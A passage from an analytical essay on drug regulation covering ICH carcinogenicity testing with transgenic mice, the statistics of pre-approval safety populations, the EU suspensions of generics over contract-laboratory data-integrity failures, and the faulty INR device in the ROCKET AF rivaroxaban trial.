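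The FDA objected. Joseph Contrera, a pharmacologist on its negotiating team, described the dispute in an interview for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2003). At first the experts on each side argued from memory, because no agency had ever checked its old files to see what the mouse studies had contributed. Contrera's team searched reviews dating back to the late 1970s and found cases in which the mouse studies had mattered, but not enough to win the argument. The team then relied on a principle from the government toxicologist Raymond Tennant, that the carcinogens most likely to harm people are those that cause tumours in more than one species. Identifying those carcinogens requires testing at least two species.

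The American consumer group Public Citizen also opposed the change. In its *HRG Comments on Draft Guideline On Testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (1996), its doctors counted 65 substances with clear evidence of causing cancer in mice but no comparable evidence in rats. The count shows that a rat study alone would miss many mouse carcinogens. It does not show how many of these endanger people, because it covered many kinds of chemicals and a tumour in a mouse does not prove a danger to humans. Public Citizen was willing to let companies try new tests, but only in addition to both lifetime studies.

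The proposal to drop the mouse study lacked support, according to a later Government of Canada consultation document, but it led to a substitute. Under the guideline that ICH approved on 16 July 1997, a company runs one long study, normally in rats, plus either a long study in a second species or a shorter test, such as six months in genetically altered mice.

Scientists breed these mice to be partway to cancer already, so a carcinogen should produce tumours within months. The p53 mouse has only one working copy of a gene that suppresses tumours, instead of the usual two. The rasH2 mouse carries extra copies of a human cancer gene, and the Tg.AC mouse carries a related gene from a virus. Contrera valued the p53 mouse because scientists could explain why it developed a tumour, which they usually could not do for an ordinary mouse, and because the same gene is altered in more than half of human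 tumours.

Nobody had validated the altered mice for screening drugs. The government laboratory that developed two of the three types had tried them on 14 or 15 compounds, with promising results. When other negotiators raised this, the FDA team replied that nobody had validated the two-year study either. Contrera questioned how that study could be called the gold standard when it was the only standard. Companies sometimes include two identical untreated groups, and he recalled that one group could have 14 animals with a given tumour while the other had only two.

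The question was fair, but raising it did not show that the new test was as good as the old one. Abraham and Ballinger also note that government bodies had often examined how well the long rodent studies predict cancer in people. The 1997 guideline itself called it critical to evaluate any new method before companies used it, and mentioned that studies were in progress.

### The industry validates the test

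The main evaluation took place after ICH had approved the test. The International Life Sciences Institute, an industry-funded research body, ran the evaluation with core funding from about 30 companies. The work involved 55 laboratories and cost $35 million. Academics and regulators sat on some subcommittees, but all nine members of the steering committee came from industry, and some had argued at ICH for dropping the long mouse study. The organisers did not consult the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization body that classifies carcinogens. One of the industry scientists told Abraham and Ballinger that he disagreed with some of IARC's classifications and considered the agency political.

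The laboratories tested 21 compounds, many of them in more than one type of mouse. Six were human carcinogens and 15 were not.

| Compounds | Correct | Wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six human carcinogens (32 tests) | 17 (53%) | 9 (28%) | 6 (19%) |
| Cause cancer in rodents but not in people | 82% | Wrong or unclear: 18% | |
| Cause cancer in neither | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Tests in the altered mice were thus good at clearing safe compounds but poor at catching dangerous ones. Even the 53% is a rough figure, because the 32 tests covered only six compounds and so were far from independent. A validation meant mainly to protect patients would have included more carcinogens, and a former senior FDA scientist told Abraham and Ballinger that regulators would have chosen different compounds. Suitable carcinogens were probably available, since a later analysis for ICH drew on 76 substances that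 IARC classes as known or probable causes of human cancer.

Companies had a reason to care more about false alarms. Their scientists had spent decades learning how to explain away liver tumours in ordinary mice, but had no such explanations for a tumour in a p53 mouse. Contrera, a regulator, remembered that companies disliked the two-year study but feared that an unfamiliar test might stop a good drug. The concern is legitimate up to a point, because most drugs that reach this stage are probably not carcinogens, and a test that wrongly flags many harmless drugs also does patients some harm.

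The guideline pairs the altered mice with a two-year rat study, so the relevant measure is how many carcinogens both tests miss. Scientists at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, where many of the altered mice originated, found that the short tests alone missed significantly more known or probable human carcinogens than the old pair of lifetime studies, but that the short test combined with a rat study did better. The British expert committee on carcinogenicity nevertheless concluded that none of the altered mice could replace the long mouse study. The FDA and the EMA accepted the industry's favourable interpretation, and companies could choose which type of mouse to use.

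### Captured or learning

Abraham and Ballinger call this regulatory capture, meaning that an agency drifts from its duty to the public towards the commercial interests of the companies it regulates. Their evidence, from documents and 53 interviews in Europe and the United States, is strongest on the validation. The industry controlled the organisation, picked the compounds and chose the experts, and regulators went along with it. Abraham and Ballinger do not claim that the capture was complete, and they judge the FDA less captured than the European regulators because it had refused to give up the second species.

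Altered mice cost about ten times as much as ordinary ones, but a company needed fewer of them for a shorter time, so it saved roughly $750,000 per drug. If the shorter test brought a very successful drug to market a year earlier, the extra year under patent could be worth a billion dollars.

Companies then chose the mouse that suited their interests. They rarely chose the Tg.AC mouse, which gave positive results for 60% of the drugs tested in it and submitted to the FDA. Regulators also accepted it only for drugs applied to the skin. By the mid-2000s companies favoured the p53 mouse, which gave negative results for 16 of 17 drugs at the FDA and all five at the EMA. Most of those 16 had tested positive in both the cell tests and the long rat study.

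Regulators and companies describe the same history as a process of learning, in which they adopted a new method with the knowledge available, watched how it performed and corrected it. In 2003 Contrera said that regulators were already asking whether the altered mice were sensitive enough, but that the negative results might also mean companies had become better at avoiding carcinogens when they designed drugs. The p53 mouse did help to remove one product, the laxative phenolphthalein. And if a drug caused tumours in rats by a mechanism that does not exist in people, a negative mouse test would be correct. Nobody knows which of the 16 drugs cause cancer in humans, so the results cannot show whether the test missed carcinogens or the drugs were safe.

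From the mid-2000s the EMA and the FDA recommended 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15, and many scientists proposed nine months of treatment instead of six. Abraham and Ballinger read the tightening as regulators protecting their reputation once the negative results had become hard to defend. Regulators who were simply learning from experience would have done the same, so the tightening does not favour either account. The design of the validation is better evidence, because the shortage of carcinogens was obvious before testing began and could have been corrected without further experience.

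The guideline also affected regulators' independence less than its signatures suggest, because each side kept applying its earlier view of mouse studies. Contrera understood that European regulators generally ignored the altered mice, so the same set of studies counted as two species in Washington and as one in Europe.

Before ICH, if Europe had stopped requiring cancer studies in mice, companies that wanted to sell in the United States would still have had to run them, and European regulators could have read the results. The common rule included the FDA's objection and applied it everywhere, but reaching agreement meant accepting a weaker test everywhere.

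### The 2022 revision drops some rat studies

In August 2022 ICH added a second part to the guideline, known as S1B(R1), which this time made the rat study optional. Companies had pressed for this for a decade, and the main evidence originally came from them. An analysis of 182 compounds from 13 companies found that when a drug showed no warning signs in a six-month rat study, no hormonal effects and no genetic damage, the two-year rat study was negative 82% of the time. The analysts judged the tumours in the other 18% to be of doubtful relevance to people.

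A company can now use existing evidence about a drug to argue that a two-year rat study would add nothing. ICH lists six kinds of evidence: the biology of the drug's target, the drug's activity on other targets, tissue changes in the six-month rat study, hormonal effects, genetic damage, and effects on the immune system. If the evidence shows that the drug is likely or unlikely to cause cancer in people, the company may ask each regulator to agree that it can skip the two-year study. If the evidence is uncertain, the company must still run it.

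Companies normally still run a mouse study even when they drop the rat study, although Europe and the industry wanted to abolish the mouse study in the 1990s. ICH prefers the short version in genetically altered mice, so a six-month mouse study may be the only dedicated cancer study that some new drugs receive. By 2022 the rasH2 mouse had replaced the other types. *Comprehensive genotoxicity and carcinogenicity assessment of molnupiravir*, a report on an antiviral drug, cites a survey of 53 drugs that found the rasH2 mouse about as sensitive as the two-year studies for genotoxic carcinogens. This is only partly reassuring, because the two-year studies matter most for non-genotoxic carcinogens.

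### Five agencies and the same 45 documents

Before changing the rule, regulators tested whether companies could predict a rat study's result in a written argument, and whether agencies reading that argument separately would agree about it. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes the test. Companies with a rat study planned or under way wrote a document on the drug's cancer risk, without using interim results, and predicted whether the study would find tumours. They placed the drug in one of four categories, two of which meant that the rat study was unnecessary because any risk to people was very unlikely.

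The FDA, the EMA and the PMDA reviewed every document, Health Canada joined in 2015, and Swissmedic joined in 2016. The reviewers did not know the name of the company or the drug. Each agency reached its own view before discussing it with the others by telephone. For 45 drugs the regulators later received the rat results as well.

| Category the agencies assigned | Drugs | Agencies unanimous | Rat study found tumours | No tumours | Unclear |
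|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause cancer in people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain, so the rat study is useful | 18 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Likely in rats but not in people | 12 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Unlikely in both | 12 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 45 | 28 | 13 | 24 | 8 |

The agencies were unanimous on 28 of the 45 drugs (62%). This probably overstates their agreement, because it counts as unanimous eight early cases for which they recorded a single agreed category whether or not they had all held the same view. Among the other 37, they agreed on 20 (54%). Kashoki and colleagues found that the FDA and the EMA initially agreed on 92% of approval decisions. Most applications end in approval, which inflates that figure, whereas the companies in this study had picked many borderline drugs.

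Companies proposed skipping the rat study for 31 of the drugs. All the agencies agreed for 12 drugs, none agreed for seven, and they split on the other 12. Bourcier and colleagues conclude that the new approach could avoid about 27% of rat studies (12 of 45), counting only the drugs for which all the agencies agreed. They warn that companies chose which drugs to submit, so the share among all new drugs could differ.

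Under the new rule, these splits between agencies would produce useful extra evidence, because a company that wants to sell a drug everywhere must satisfy the agency that is hardest to convince. If that agency insists on the rat study, every regulator can read the result. At least one agency objected to 19 of the 31 proposals. Usually two or more objected, and they were not always the same ones, so one cautious regulator does not explain the disagreement. Vahle and colleagues attribute much of it to gaps in the companies' documents. As companies learn what reviewers expect to read, the splits may become rarer, which would also reduce the extra evidence they happen to produce.

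The document for a heart drug, case 122, described a six-month study in which female rats had heavier wombs than normal. Several agencies read it separately, without knowing whose drug it was. Neither the company nor any agency recognised the heavier wombs as a warning, and no agency disagreed that the drug was unlikely to cause cancer in rats or people. The two-year rat study then found womb cancers at about twice the exposure expected in patients. The agencies learned what they had missed only because that study was still running when they read the document.

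Case 122 was one of the 12 drugs for which every agency would have let the company skip the study. With only 12 cases, the true rate of unexpected results like this one could be anywhere from well under 1% to more than a third. The tumours do not prove that the drug would harm people, and Bourcier and colleagues recommend studying the mechanism further in such cases. The 2022 guideline now treats unexplained changes in the weight of reproductive organs as a possible sign of cancer risk. The regulators learned this by comparing their predictions with completed studies, which will be harder for drugs whose rat studies never take place.

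This study was still a better test than the earlier validation of the mice. Regulators reviewed the documents blind, set a minimum number of cases in advance and published the failures. They also read the rat results more cautiously than the companies did. Of the 31 studies the companies called negative, the agencies agreed on 24 and considered seven unclear.

### What 1,500 people can show

Guideline E1 sets out how many people should take a drug during its development if the drug is for the long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life, such as raised cholesterol. The European Medicines Agency published it as *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), and the FDA published it in the United States as *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995).

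| People who take the drug | For how long | What the number is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any time, however short | Overall safety, including common short-term side effects |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | Whether side effects grow or fade, and delayed ones that affect 0.5% to 5% |
| At least 100 | One year | That a serious harm, if none has appeared, probably affects no more than 3% |

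Regulators make exceptions to these expectations. They want more people if animal studies or related drugs suggest a late harm, if the benefit is small, or if healthy people will take the drug. They accept fewer if the disease is rare. Japan accepted between 500 and 1,500 in total, because companies there had to monitor patients after launch. The United States and Japan wanted the one-year results before approval, while Europe would accept them afterwards. Australia adopted the guideline without that section, and the TGA asks for all the necessary safety data in the initial application.

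The guideline openly accepts a limit: drug development "is not expected to characterise rare adverse events", such as those affecting fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The calculation behind such limits is short. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in a proportion p of the people who take it. One person escapes with probability 1 − p, and n people all escape with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

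when p is small. To find the highest rate that could plausibly leave no trace, set this probability to 5%. Then np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,500 people take a drug and none has the reaction, one can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. With 100 people the limit is 3%, the figure E1 gives for one-year treatment.

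A harm that affects 1 in 500 patients is rare to a doctor, but it would affect 2,000 in a million users. One that affects 1 in 10,000 would affect 100, and a trial programme of 1,500 patients will probably include no cases. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−1,500/10,000), or 14%.

| True rate of the harm | Chance of at least one case among 1,500 | Chance among 4,500 | People needed for a 95% chance |
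|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 500 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 99% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 36% | 30,000 |

Researchers may also see a case without recognising that the drug caused it. A reaction that almost never happens without the drug, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young person, may stand out, but a heart attack does not. If 1% of patients would have a heart attack anyway and a drug raises that to 1.5%, a trial needs about 7,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

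### One large programme or three small ones

Without harmonisation, three regulators might each have demanded their own trials in 1,500 people. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, each programme would have an 86% chance of including no cases. The chance that all three include none is 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86, or 64%, so the chance of at least one case is 36%. A single shared programme of 4,500 people would have the same chance. In this calculation, the improvement comes from the extra 3,000 people, regardless of whose trial they joined.

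Separate programmes can even be worse. Reviewers may put one strange case down to bad luck and become suspicious only at the second, so three agencies could each see one case and dismiss it. Among 4,500 people in one programme, the chance of at least two cases is 7.5%. If the same people are split among three programmes and no regulator sees the others' data, the chance that any one regulator sees at least two cases is only 3%.

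If a company replaces three programmes of 1,500 people with one, it loses evidence about rare harms from 3,000 people, which even five careful reviews of the remaining 1,500 cannot replace. Putting all 4,500 people into a single programme loses none of that evidence and may add to it. ICH's aim of avoiding duplicate trials is therefore compatible with the need to detect rare harms only if some of the savings go into larger trials.

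The calculation assumes that the records are true and that every patient faces the same risk. Separate programmes still help if one contractor invents results, or if one trial's rules exclude the most vulnerable people, as the rimonabant trials did by removing patients who began taking antidepressants. Enrolling more people in the same badly designed trial would not have revealed that problem.

### How many people take a drug before approval

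European law sets no formal minimum for the size of the studies, according to *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, so companies mostly choose enough patients to show whether the drug works. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers all 498 medicines with new active substances that the EU approved centrally between 2011 and 2023. It counts everyone who took at least one dose, including healthy volunteers. Applying the rule of three to its medians shows what a typical programme of each kind could detect.

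| Kind of medicine | Median number of people | Highest rate that could leave no trace | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 9,772 | About 1 in 3,300 | 62% |
| Long-term medicines, except orphan drugs | 2,253 | About 1 in 750 | 20% |
| All medicines except orphan drugs | 1,787 | About 1 in 600 | 16% |
| Cancer medicines | 588 | About 1 in 200 | 6% |
| Orphan drugs | 333 | About 1 in 110 | 3% |

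The rows overlap, since some cancer medicines are also orphan drugs. The long-term medicines that E1 was written for were usually tested in more than 1,500 people. About half of all the medicines were tested in fewer than 1,000. Most of these do not breach the guideline, because E1 does not cover life-threatening diseases and makes an exception for rare ones. For a fatal cancer with no good treatment, an unknown harm that affects 1 in 500 patients may be a risk worth taking.

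Bouwman and colleagues report that only 54% of the 154 long-term medicines met the recommendation for six months' treatment and 73% the one for a year. They took the minimum total to be 1,000 people, lower than E1's 1,500. For 57 of the 154 medicines, the public assessment reports did not say how many people had taken the drug for six months, and the researchers counted these as not meeting the recommendation. Only 14 were known to have fewer than 300 such patients, and only five were known to have fewer than 100 treated for a year. The shortfall may therefore lie more in what the EMA publishes than in what companies study. Many long-term orphan drugs did fall short. Of the 101, 40 were known to have fewer than 300 people treated for six months, and only one met the recommendation.

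The median number of patients studied for all new medicines has also fallen, from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 since 2017. Fewer people are available to study for medicines that treat rare diseases or narrowly defined groups of patients, which probably explains much of the decline. For common conditions, a company that can file one programme everywhere has no regulatory reason to study three times as many people.

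Regulators approved 410 of the 498 medicines (82%) with plans for further safety monitoring. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people requires 30,000 patients, and the only realistic way to reach that number is to monitor people who take the drug after approval. This monitoring can at least give regulators separate evidence again, because each country collects reports from its own patients.

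## Contract laboratories and the ROCKET AF trial: faulty evidence before several regulators

The calculation about 1,500 patients depends on the trial records being accurate, but some errors enter the results before the sponsor starts writing the dossier. In 2014 and again by 2023, European inspectors found that they could not trust a contract laboratory whose studies supported hundreds of generic medicines. Between the two cases, regulators learned that the main trial of a widely used blood thinner had relied on a defective blood-testing device.

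### One laboratory, hundreds of generics

A generic is a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired. Its maker runs a bioequivalence study instead of repeating the original clinical trials. CPhI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies* explains that this study is meant to show that the copy produces the same amount of active substance in the body as the original. Typically a few dozen healthy volunteers take the generic on one occasion and the original on another, with a break in between to clear the drug from their blood. Staff draw blood many times over a day or more, and a laboratory measures the drug in each sample.

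Statisticians calculate the ratio of generic to original for two results, the highest concentration the drug reaches in the blood and the total exposure over time. Regulators usually accept the generic if the 90% confidence intervals around both ratios lie between 80% and 125%. A generic that delivers 95% of the original's exposure, with an interval from 88% to 103%, would pass. With fewer volunteers, the interval might run from 78% to 116%, and the same tablet would fail. The proof that a generic works like the original therefore consists of several hundred blood measurements from one clinic and one laboratory.

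Most generic companies hire CROs, many of them in India, which have the volunteers, beds and instruments ready and can run these studies cheaply. One study can support many products, because a company may license its dossier to others that sell the same tablet under their own names, a study of one strength often covers the rest, and each country issues its own authorisation. Competing companies may therefore depend on the same few technicians without knowing it.

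### What the French and Spanish inspectors found

GVK Biosciences ran bioequivalence studies in Hyderabad for companies that sold generics in Europe. *EMA Recommends Suspending Drugs over GVK Data Integrity Issues* (Mezher, 2015) reports that inspectors from the French medicines agency, ANSM, visited the site in May 2014 and alleged "systemic" data manipulation. Staff had falsified electrocardiograms, the heart tracings used to check volunteers' health. Nine years later the Spanish agency, AEMPS, inspected Synapse Labs in Pune. *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024), a summary by the law firm Walder Wyss, lists irregular study data, poor documentation, and computer systems and procedures that could not manage the data properly.

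| | GVK Biosciences | Synapse Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem | French inspectors, May 2014 | Spanish inspectors, who prompted an EMA review in July 2023 |
| What the EMA reviewed | Over 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines | Over 400 medicines |
| First recommendation | January 2015 | 15 December 2023 |
| After companies asked for a re-examination | About 700 to be suspended, about 300 kept | Suspension of numerous generics confirmed |
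| Next step | European Commission to issue a binding decision, from May 2015 | Commission asked member states to suspend, 24 May 2024 |

The GVK count lists each strength and form of a medicine separately, so 700 entries represent far fewer than 700 drugs.

Heart tracings are not used to calculate bioequivalence, so the manipulation that inspectors proved at GVK did not affect the drug levels on which the approvals rested. The companies could reasonably ask why they should lose their products over it. GaBI Online's *EMA recommends suspending generics from GVK Bio* reports the EMA's answer that the abnormalities were systematic and had gone on for five years. That reasoning seems right, because a regulator takes a laboratory's word for nearly everything it reports and has little reason to believe the blood results of a clinic whose staff invented heart tracings for years.

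The finding at Synapse was that nobody could verify the test data. The European Commission gave as its reason "insufficient evidence about the reliability of testing data", according to a statement reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024). If a computer system does not reliably record who changed a result and when, neither an inspector nor the company that paid for the study can tell an honest correction from a false one.

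The EMA found no evidence that GVK's conduct had harmed anyone or made a medicine less effective, but this is limited reassurance because a weak generic could go unnoticed. If a blood-pressure tablet delivered a fifth less drug than it should, the patient's pressure would be slightly high, and the doctor would probably raise the dose without suspecting the tablet. Nobody would report a side effect. Most of the suspended generics may still have been good copies, since it is not very hard to make a simple tablet that dissolves like the original.

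The 300 or so products that stayed on the market, about three in ten, had enough data from other sources to support approval without the laboratory's studies. That share is a rough measure of how much separate evidence supported this group of medicines. Only one product, a 5 mg tablet of the blood-pressure drug nebivolol, escaped suspension at the re-examination because its maker had dealt with the concerns about the study itself, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA re-confirms drug suspensions due to faulty trial data from GVK Biosciences* (2015).

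### Which regulators had accepted the studies, and who acted

National authorities across the EU had approved these generics. According to EMA's *GVK Biosciences*, the affected products were authorised in Europe mainly on the basis of clinical studies at the Hyderabad site. The Synapse products had been approved through national procedures or through the decentralised and mutual recognition procedures, in which one country's agency leads the assessment and the others normally accept it. In those two shared procedures, several countries could therefore approve a product after only one agency had examined the study in detail.

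Having more assessors read the reports would hardly have helped. GVK's reports had the same kinds of tables and statistics as those from an honest laboratory, and an assessor who recalculated the confidence interval would have got the same result as the company. The French inspectors found the problem because they went to Hyderabad and looked at the original records, not because they knew more about bioequivalence than the assessors who had passed the studies.

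Some European authorities suspended GVK products as an interim measure, while others waited for the EMA. There was a practical reason to wait, because an authority that acts alone can cause shortages at home over a finding that a fuller review might narrow. The Commission's decision then bound every member state, whether or not it had taken interim measures. It had no force outside the EU's system, so a regulator elsewhere with a GVK study on file had to interpret the French report for itself.

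Even inside the EU, the suspensions had exceptions. A national authority could keep a medicine on the market if it was critically important and the alternatives could not meet patients' needs. Its maker then had 12 months to supply new data. Some patients therefore kept taking tablets whose evidence regulators no longer trusted. This is reasonable when, for example, patients would otherwise have no epilepsy drug, because a doubtful copy might harm them but stopping treatment certainly would.

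US findings also reached European regulators. After the FDA criticised Synchron Research Services, in Ahmedabad, the EMA made similar criticisms and recommended suspending around 100 generics the firm had tested, according to Citeline's *EMA Recommends Dozens Of Suspensions Over Flawed Synchron Studies*. EMA's *Synchron Research Service* gives serious concerns about the company's quality management as the reason.

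Reviewers might have detected the problem at a fourth Indian firm, Panexcell in Mumbai, without an inspection. Austrian and German inspectors found that its blood samples from different people were exceptionally similar. Two people rarely absorb and clear a drug at the same rate, so near-identical concentration curves suggest that somebody measured one person's blood twice. A statistician with the raw concentrations could look for such pairs within one study or across all the studies a firm has submitted. This check catches only careless fraud, because changing each figure by a few per cent would defeat it. It would also not have exposed GVK's heart tracings.

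### The device behind the warfarin doses

Bayer and the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Janssen developed rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, and sell it as Xarelto. One of its main uses is preventing strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. The evidence for that use came from ROCKET AF, a trial of more than 14,000 patients at 1,178 sites in 45 countries. Half took rivaroxaban and half took warfarin, the standard treatment since the 1950s.

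Warfarin is hard to dose, so doctors measure how slowly the patient's blood clots, using the international normalised ratio (INR), and adjust the dose to keep the reading between 2 and 3. Below 2, the patient is at greater risk of a stroke. The risk of bleeding climbs steeply as the reading rises, and above 4 the doctor needs to cut the dose. An instrument that reads too low would lead doctors to give too much warfarin. Patients on warfarin would then bleed more, and rivaroxaban would look safer by comparison.

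ROCKET AF measured INR with a portable device called INRatio, from the company HemoSense (later Alere). To keep patients and doctors from knowing who was taking which drug, the manufacturer altered the device to display a seven-digit code instead of the reading. The doctor gave the code to a central system, which returned the real INR for a patient on warfarin and an invented, plausible one for a patient on rivaroxaban. The protocol told sites to use no other INR test except in an emergency. These measures helped keep the trial blind, but they also removed the usual way for a doctor to discover a faulty device, which is to send a second sample to the hospital laboratory.

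In 2011, two FDA reviewers, unaware that the device was faulty, recommended against approving the drug for atrial fibrillation. They objected that warfarin had not had a fair test, because patients taking it had spent only 55% of their time in the target range, less than in the trials of competing drugs. The FDA's outside advisers nevertheless voted 9–2 for the drug, with one abstention, according to the New England Journal of Medicine's cardiology blog, and the FDA approved it that year.

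### Eight years of warnings

Deborah Cohen's *BMJ* investigation, *Manufacturer failed to disclose faulty device in rivaroxaban trial* (2016), pieced together who had known of the problem. It draws partly on filings by patients who were suing the companies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | The FDA warns HemoSense that it had information showing its devices gave "clinically significant erroneous values" |
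| Early 2007 | Members of the trial's executive committee question the device's accuracy in emails to Janssen |
| Early 2008 | Janssen starts a programme that lets worried doctors send blood to a central laboratory for a recheck |
| March 2011 | The FDA, while reviewing rivaroxaban, asks Janssen about the device's accuracy |
| December 2014 | Alere and the FDA announce a recall notice, because the device can read far too low in patients with certain conditions |
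| September 2015 | The *BMJ* asks the companies about the device, and they inform regulators |
| February 2016 | The EMA publishes its reassessment |
| May 2016 | The EMA learns of the recheck programme from the *BMJ* |
| October 2016 | The FDA publishes its conclusions |

The recheck programme received 149 samples, 71 of them from patients on warfarin, and Janssen's lawyers counted 16 in which the device and the laboratory disagreed. Only warfarin patients had real readings to compare, so the disagreement rate was 23% of their samples. This cannot be the rate for the whole trial, because doctors sent in blood only when a reading looked wrong. According to the plaintiffs, Janssen gave the FDA neither these results nor its thousands of other laboratory readings when the agency asked in 2011. Peter Rothwell, who sat on the trial's safety board, does not remember hearing about the programme.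 The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that Bayer denied the investigation's central claim and said that it and Janssen had ensured that authorities received all the information they required.

The companies said they took nine months after the recall to write to regulators because Alere's notice gave part numbers that did not match the trial's devices, and because Alere had contacted only customers who bought after 2009. The EMA accepted this explanation but said Bayer was still responsible for keeping track of instruments used in its trials, even after the trials ended.

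The FDA cleared the device in 2002 through a route that requires no clinical studies. Its 2005 letter is harder to explain away, because it shows that the agency had serious doubts about the device before ROCKET AF had treated many patients. The agency's drug reviewers later asked the right question, but they put it to the sponsor.

### A second measurement of the same blood

EMA's *Assessment report Xarelto* (2016) describes how the companies reassessed the trial using the recall notice, which warned of low readings in patients with anaemia, infections, inflammation and a few other conditions. They removed the affected patients or treatment periods and recalculated the results three ways. Even the strictest version, which dropped 31% of patients, raised the ratio of bleeding rates only from 1.03 to 1.08, where a ratio above 1 favours warfarin.

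During its calls with the companies, the EMA then learned that the trial had a second set of readings. At weeks 12 and 24, staff had sent blood samples to a central laboratory to study how rivaroxaban affects clotting. The EMA realised that the results from warfarin patients could be converted into INR values and compared with the device's readings from the same day.

| Laboratory INR at week 12 | Device read below 2 | Device read 2–3 | Device read 3–4 | Device read above 4 | Patients |
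|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 1,239 | 96 | 8 | 13 | 1,356 |
| 2–3 (target) | 604 | 1,740 | 50 | 11 | 2,405 |
| 3–4 | 54 | 793 | 358 | 33 | 1,238 |
| Above 4 | 47 | 172 | 291 | 257 | 767 |

The device read about 13% lower than the laboratory on average. According to the laboratory, 2,005 of these 5,766 patients had an INR above the target range. The device showed 1,066 of them, more than half, as within or below the range. It also gave readings below the range for a quarter of the correctly dosed patients, which would encourage a doctor to raise their dose.

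The gap was the same whether or not a patient had one of the conditions in the recall notice. The companies' first analysis had therefore removed the wrong patients, and the EMA acknowledged that this analysis had not captured the problem. The table also weakens the EMA's earlier reassurance about bleeding. Patients on warfarin had seemed to spend too much time below the target range, which should have reduced bleeding and so offset any harm from the device. But those readings came from the device too. At week 12, the laboratory found 35% of patients above the range and 24% below it, while the device had shown 18% above and 34% below.

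### What the agencies and their critics concluded

The EMA next asked whether patients with mismatched readings had bled more. They had bled slightly more, with 14.0 bleeds per 100 patient-years against 12.9 for patients whose two readings at week 12 fell in the same range. A similar pattern appeared among patients on rivaroxaban, whose doses did not depend on the device, so the mismatch may partly mark people who were likely to bleed anyway. Analyses requested by the EMA adjusted the warfarin results for the error, and the comparison with rivaroxaban hardly changed. In trials for other kinds of clot, which had not used the device, rivaroxaban had caused fewer major bleeds than warfarin. The yearly rate of major bleeding on warfarin in ROCKET AF, about 3.5%, was also close to the 3.1% to 3.6% in three trials of competing drugs. The agency kept the approval. It also left the label unchanged,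 partly because it thought extra detail would confuse doctors.

The trial's leaders reached the same conclusion in the *New England Journal*. Their first re-analysis, in February 2016, used only the conditions in the recall notice. After Robert Powell, a former FDA pharmacologist, objected, Patel, Hellkamp and Fox (2016) analysed the paired samples in *Point-of-Care Warfarin Monitoring in the ROCKET AF Trial*. They reported discrepancies in only 13% of the warfarin patients' samples at either date and in 4% at both. Their figure is lower than the EMA's mainly because they used an international standard that lets a device differ from the laboratory by up to 30% in this range. If the laboratory found 4.2 and the device 3.0, the standard would count the readings as agreeing, although the first calls for a lower dose and the second for no change. The EMA's categories, by contrast, counted a laboratory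 reading of 3.1 and a device reading of 2.9 as a mismatch, although the difference is too small to worry a doctor.

When Patel and colleagues excluded everyone with a discrepancy, rivaroxaban patients had slightly fewer bleeds than warfarin patients. One would expect the opposite if the device had been inflating the bleeding on warfarin. For strokes, the ratio of rivaroxaban to warfarin was 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.45. The trial had set 1.46 as the limit for calling rivaroxaban no worse than warfarin, so that conclusion only just held. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that a full answer would need paired readings throughout the trial, which do not exist.

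FDA (2016) judged the effects on strokes and bleeding "minimal" after three reviews of its own, by clinicians, statisticians and clinical pharmacologists. Its reviewers also found an average error of 13%. Cohen, in a comment to MedPage Today's *FDA Reaffirms Safety and Efficacy of Rivaroxaban* (2016), pointed out that, according to the FDA's work, the ratio for major bleeding could be as high as 1.16 instead of 1.05. At the trial's rates, that would mean roughly one extra major bleed a year for every 200 patients who took rivaroxaban instead of accurately monitored warfarin, compared with about one for every 670 under the original result. The FDA considered this acceptable, provided that more accurate dosing would not also have changed how well warfarin prevented strokes. It thought the modelling too difficult to describe concisely on a label.

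Thomas Marciniak, who had re-read the rosiglitazone case reports at the FDA, called the EMA's review a "whitewash". Steven Nissen, one of the two advisers who had voted against the drug in 2011, said that nobody could know what the trial would have found with an accurate device. Carl Heneghan of Oxford wanted a new, independent trial. Sanjay Kaul, another of the FDA's advisers, accepted the finding and was reassured that the FDA, the EMA, the sponsor and the trial's leaders at Duke agreed.

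That agreement deserves less weight than Kaul gave it. All four worked from the same two days of paired samples, which cover about 7% of the INR tests in warfarin patients. They usefully checked one another's arithmetic and assumptions, but no further analysis could recover a patient's INR on a day when only the device had measured it. The trials in other kinds of clot and a later FDA study of patient records do add evidence, because they cover other patients. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Mini-Sentinel Assessment Confirms Safety and Effectiveness of XARELTO® (rivaroxaban)* (2018) reports that the FDA study linked the drug to fewer ischaemic strokes (those caused by clots) than warfarin. This is the company's own account, and patients in ordinary care are not randomly assigned to a drug. The agencies were probably right to leave rivaroxaban on the market. They were less justified in leaving the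 label unchanged, since a doctor choosing between the two drugs would want to know that the bleeding comparison was uncertain.

### Inspections, second measurements and the speed of a shared alarm

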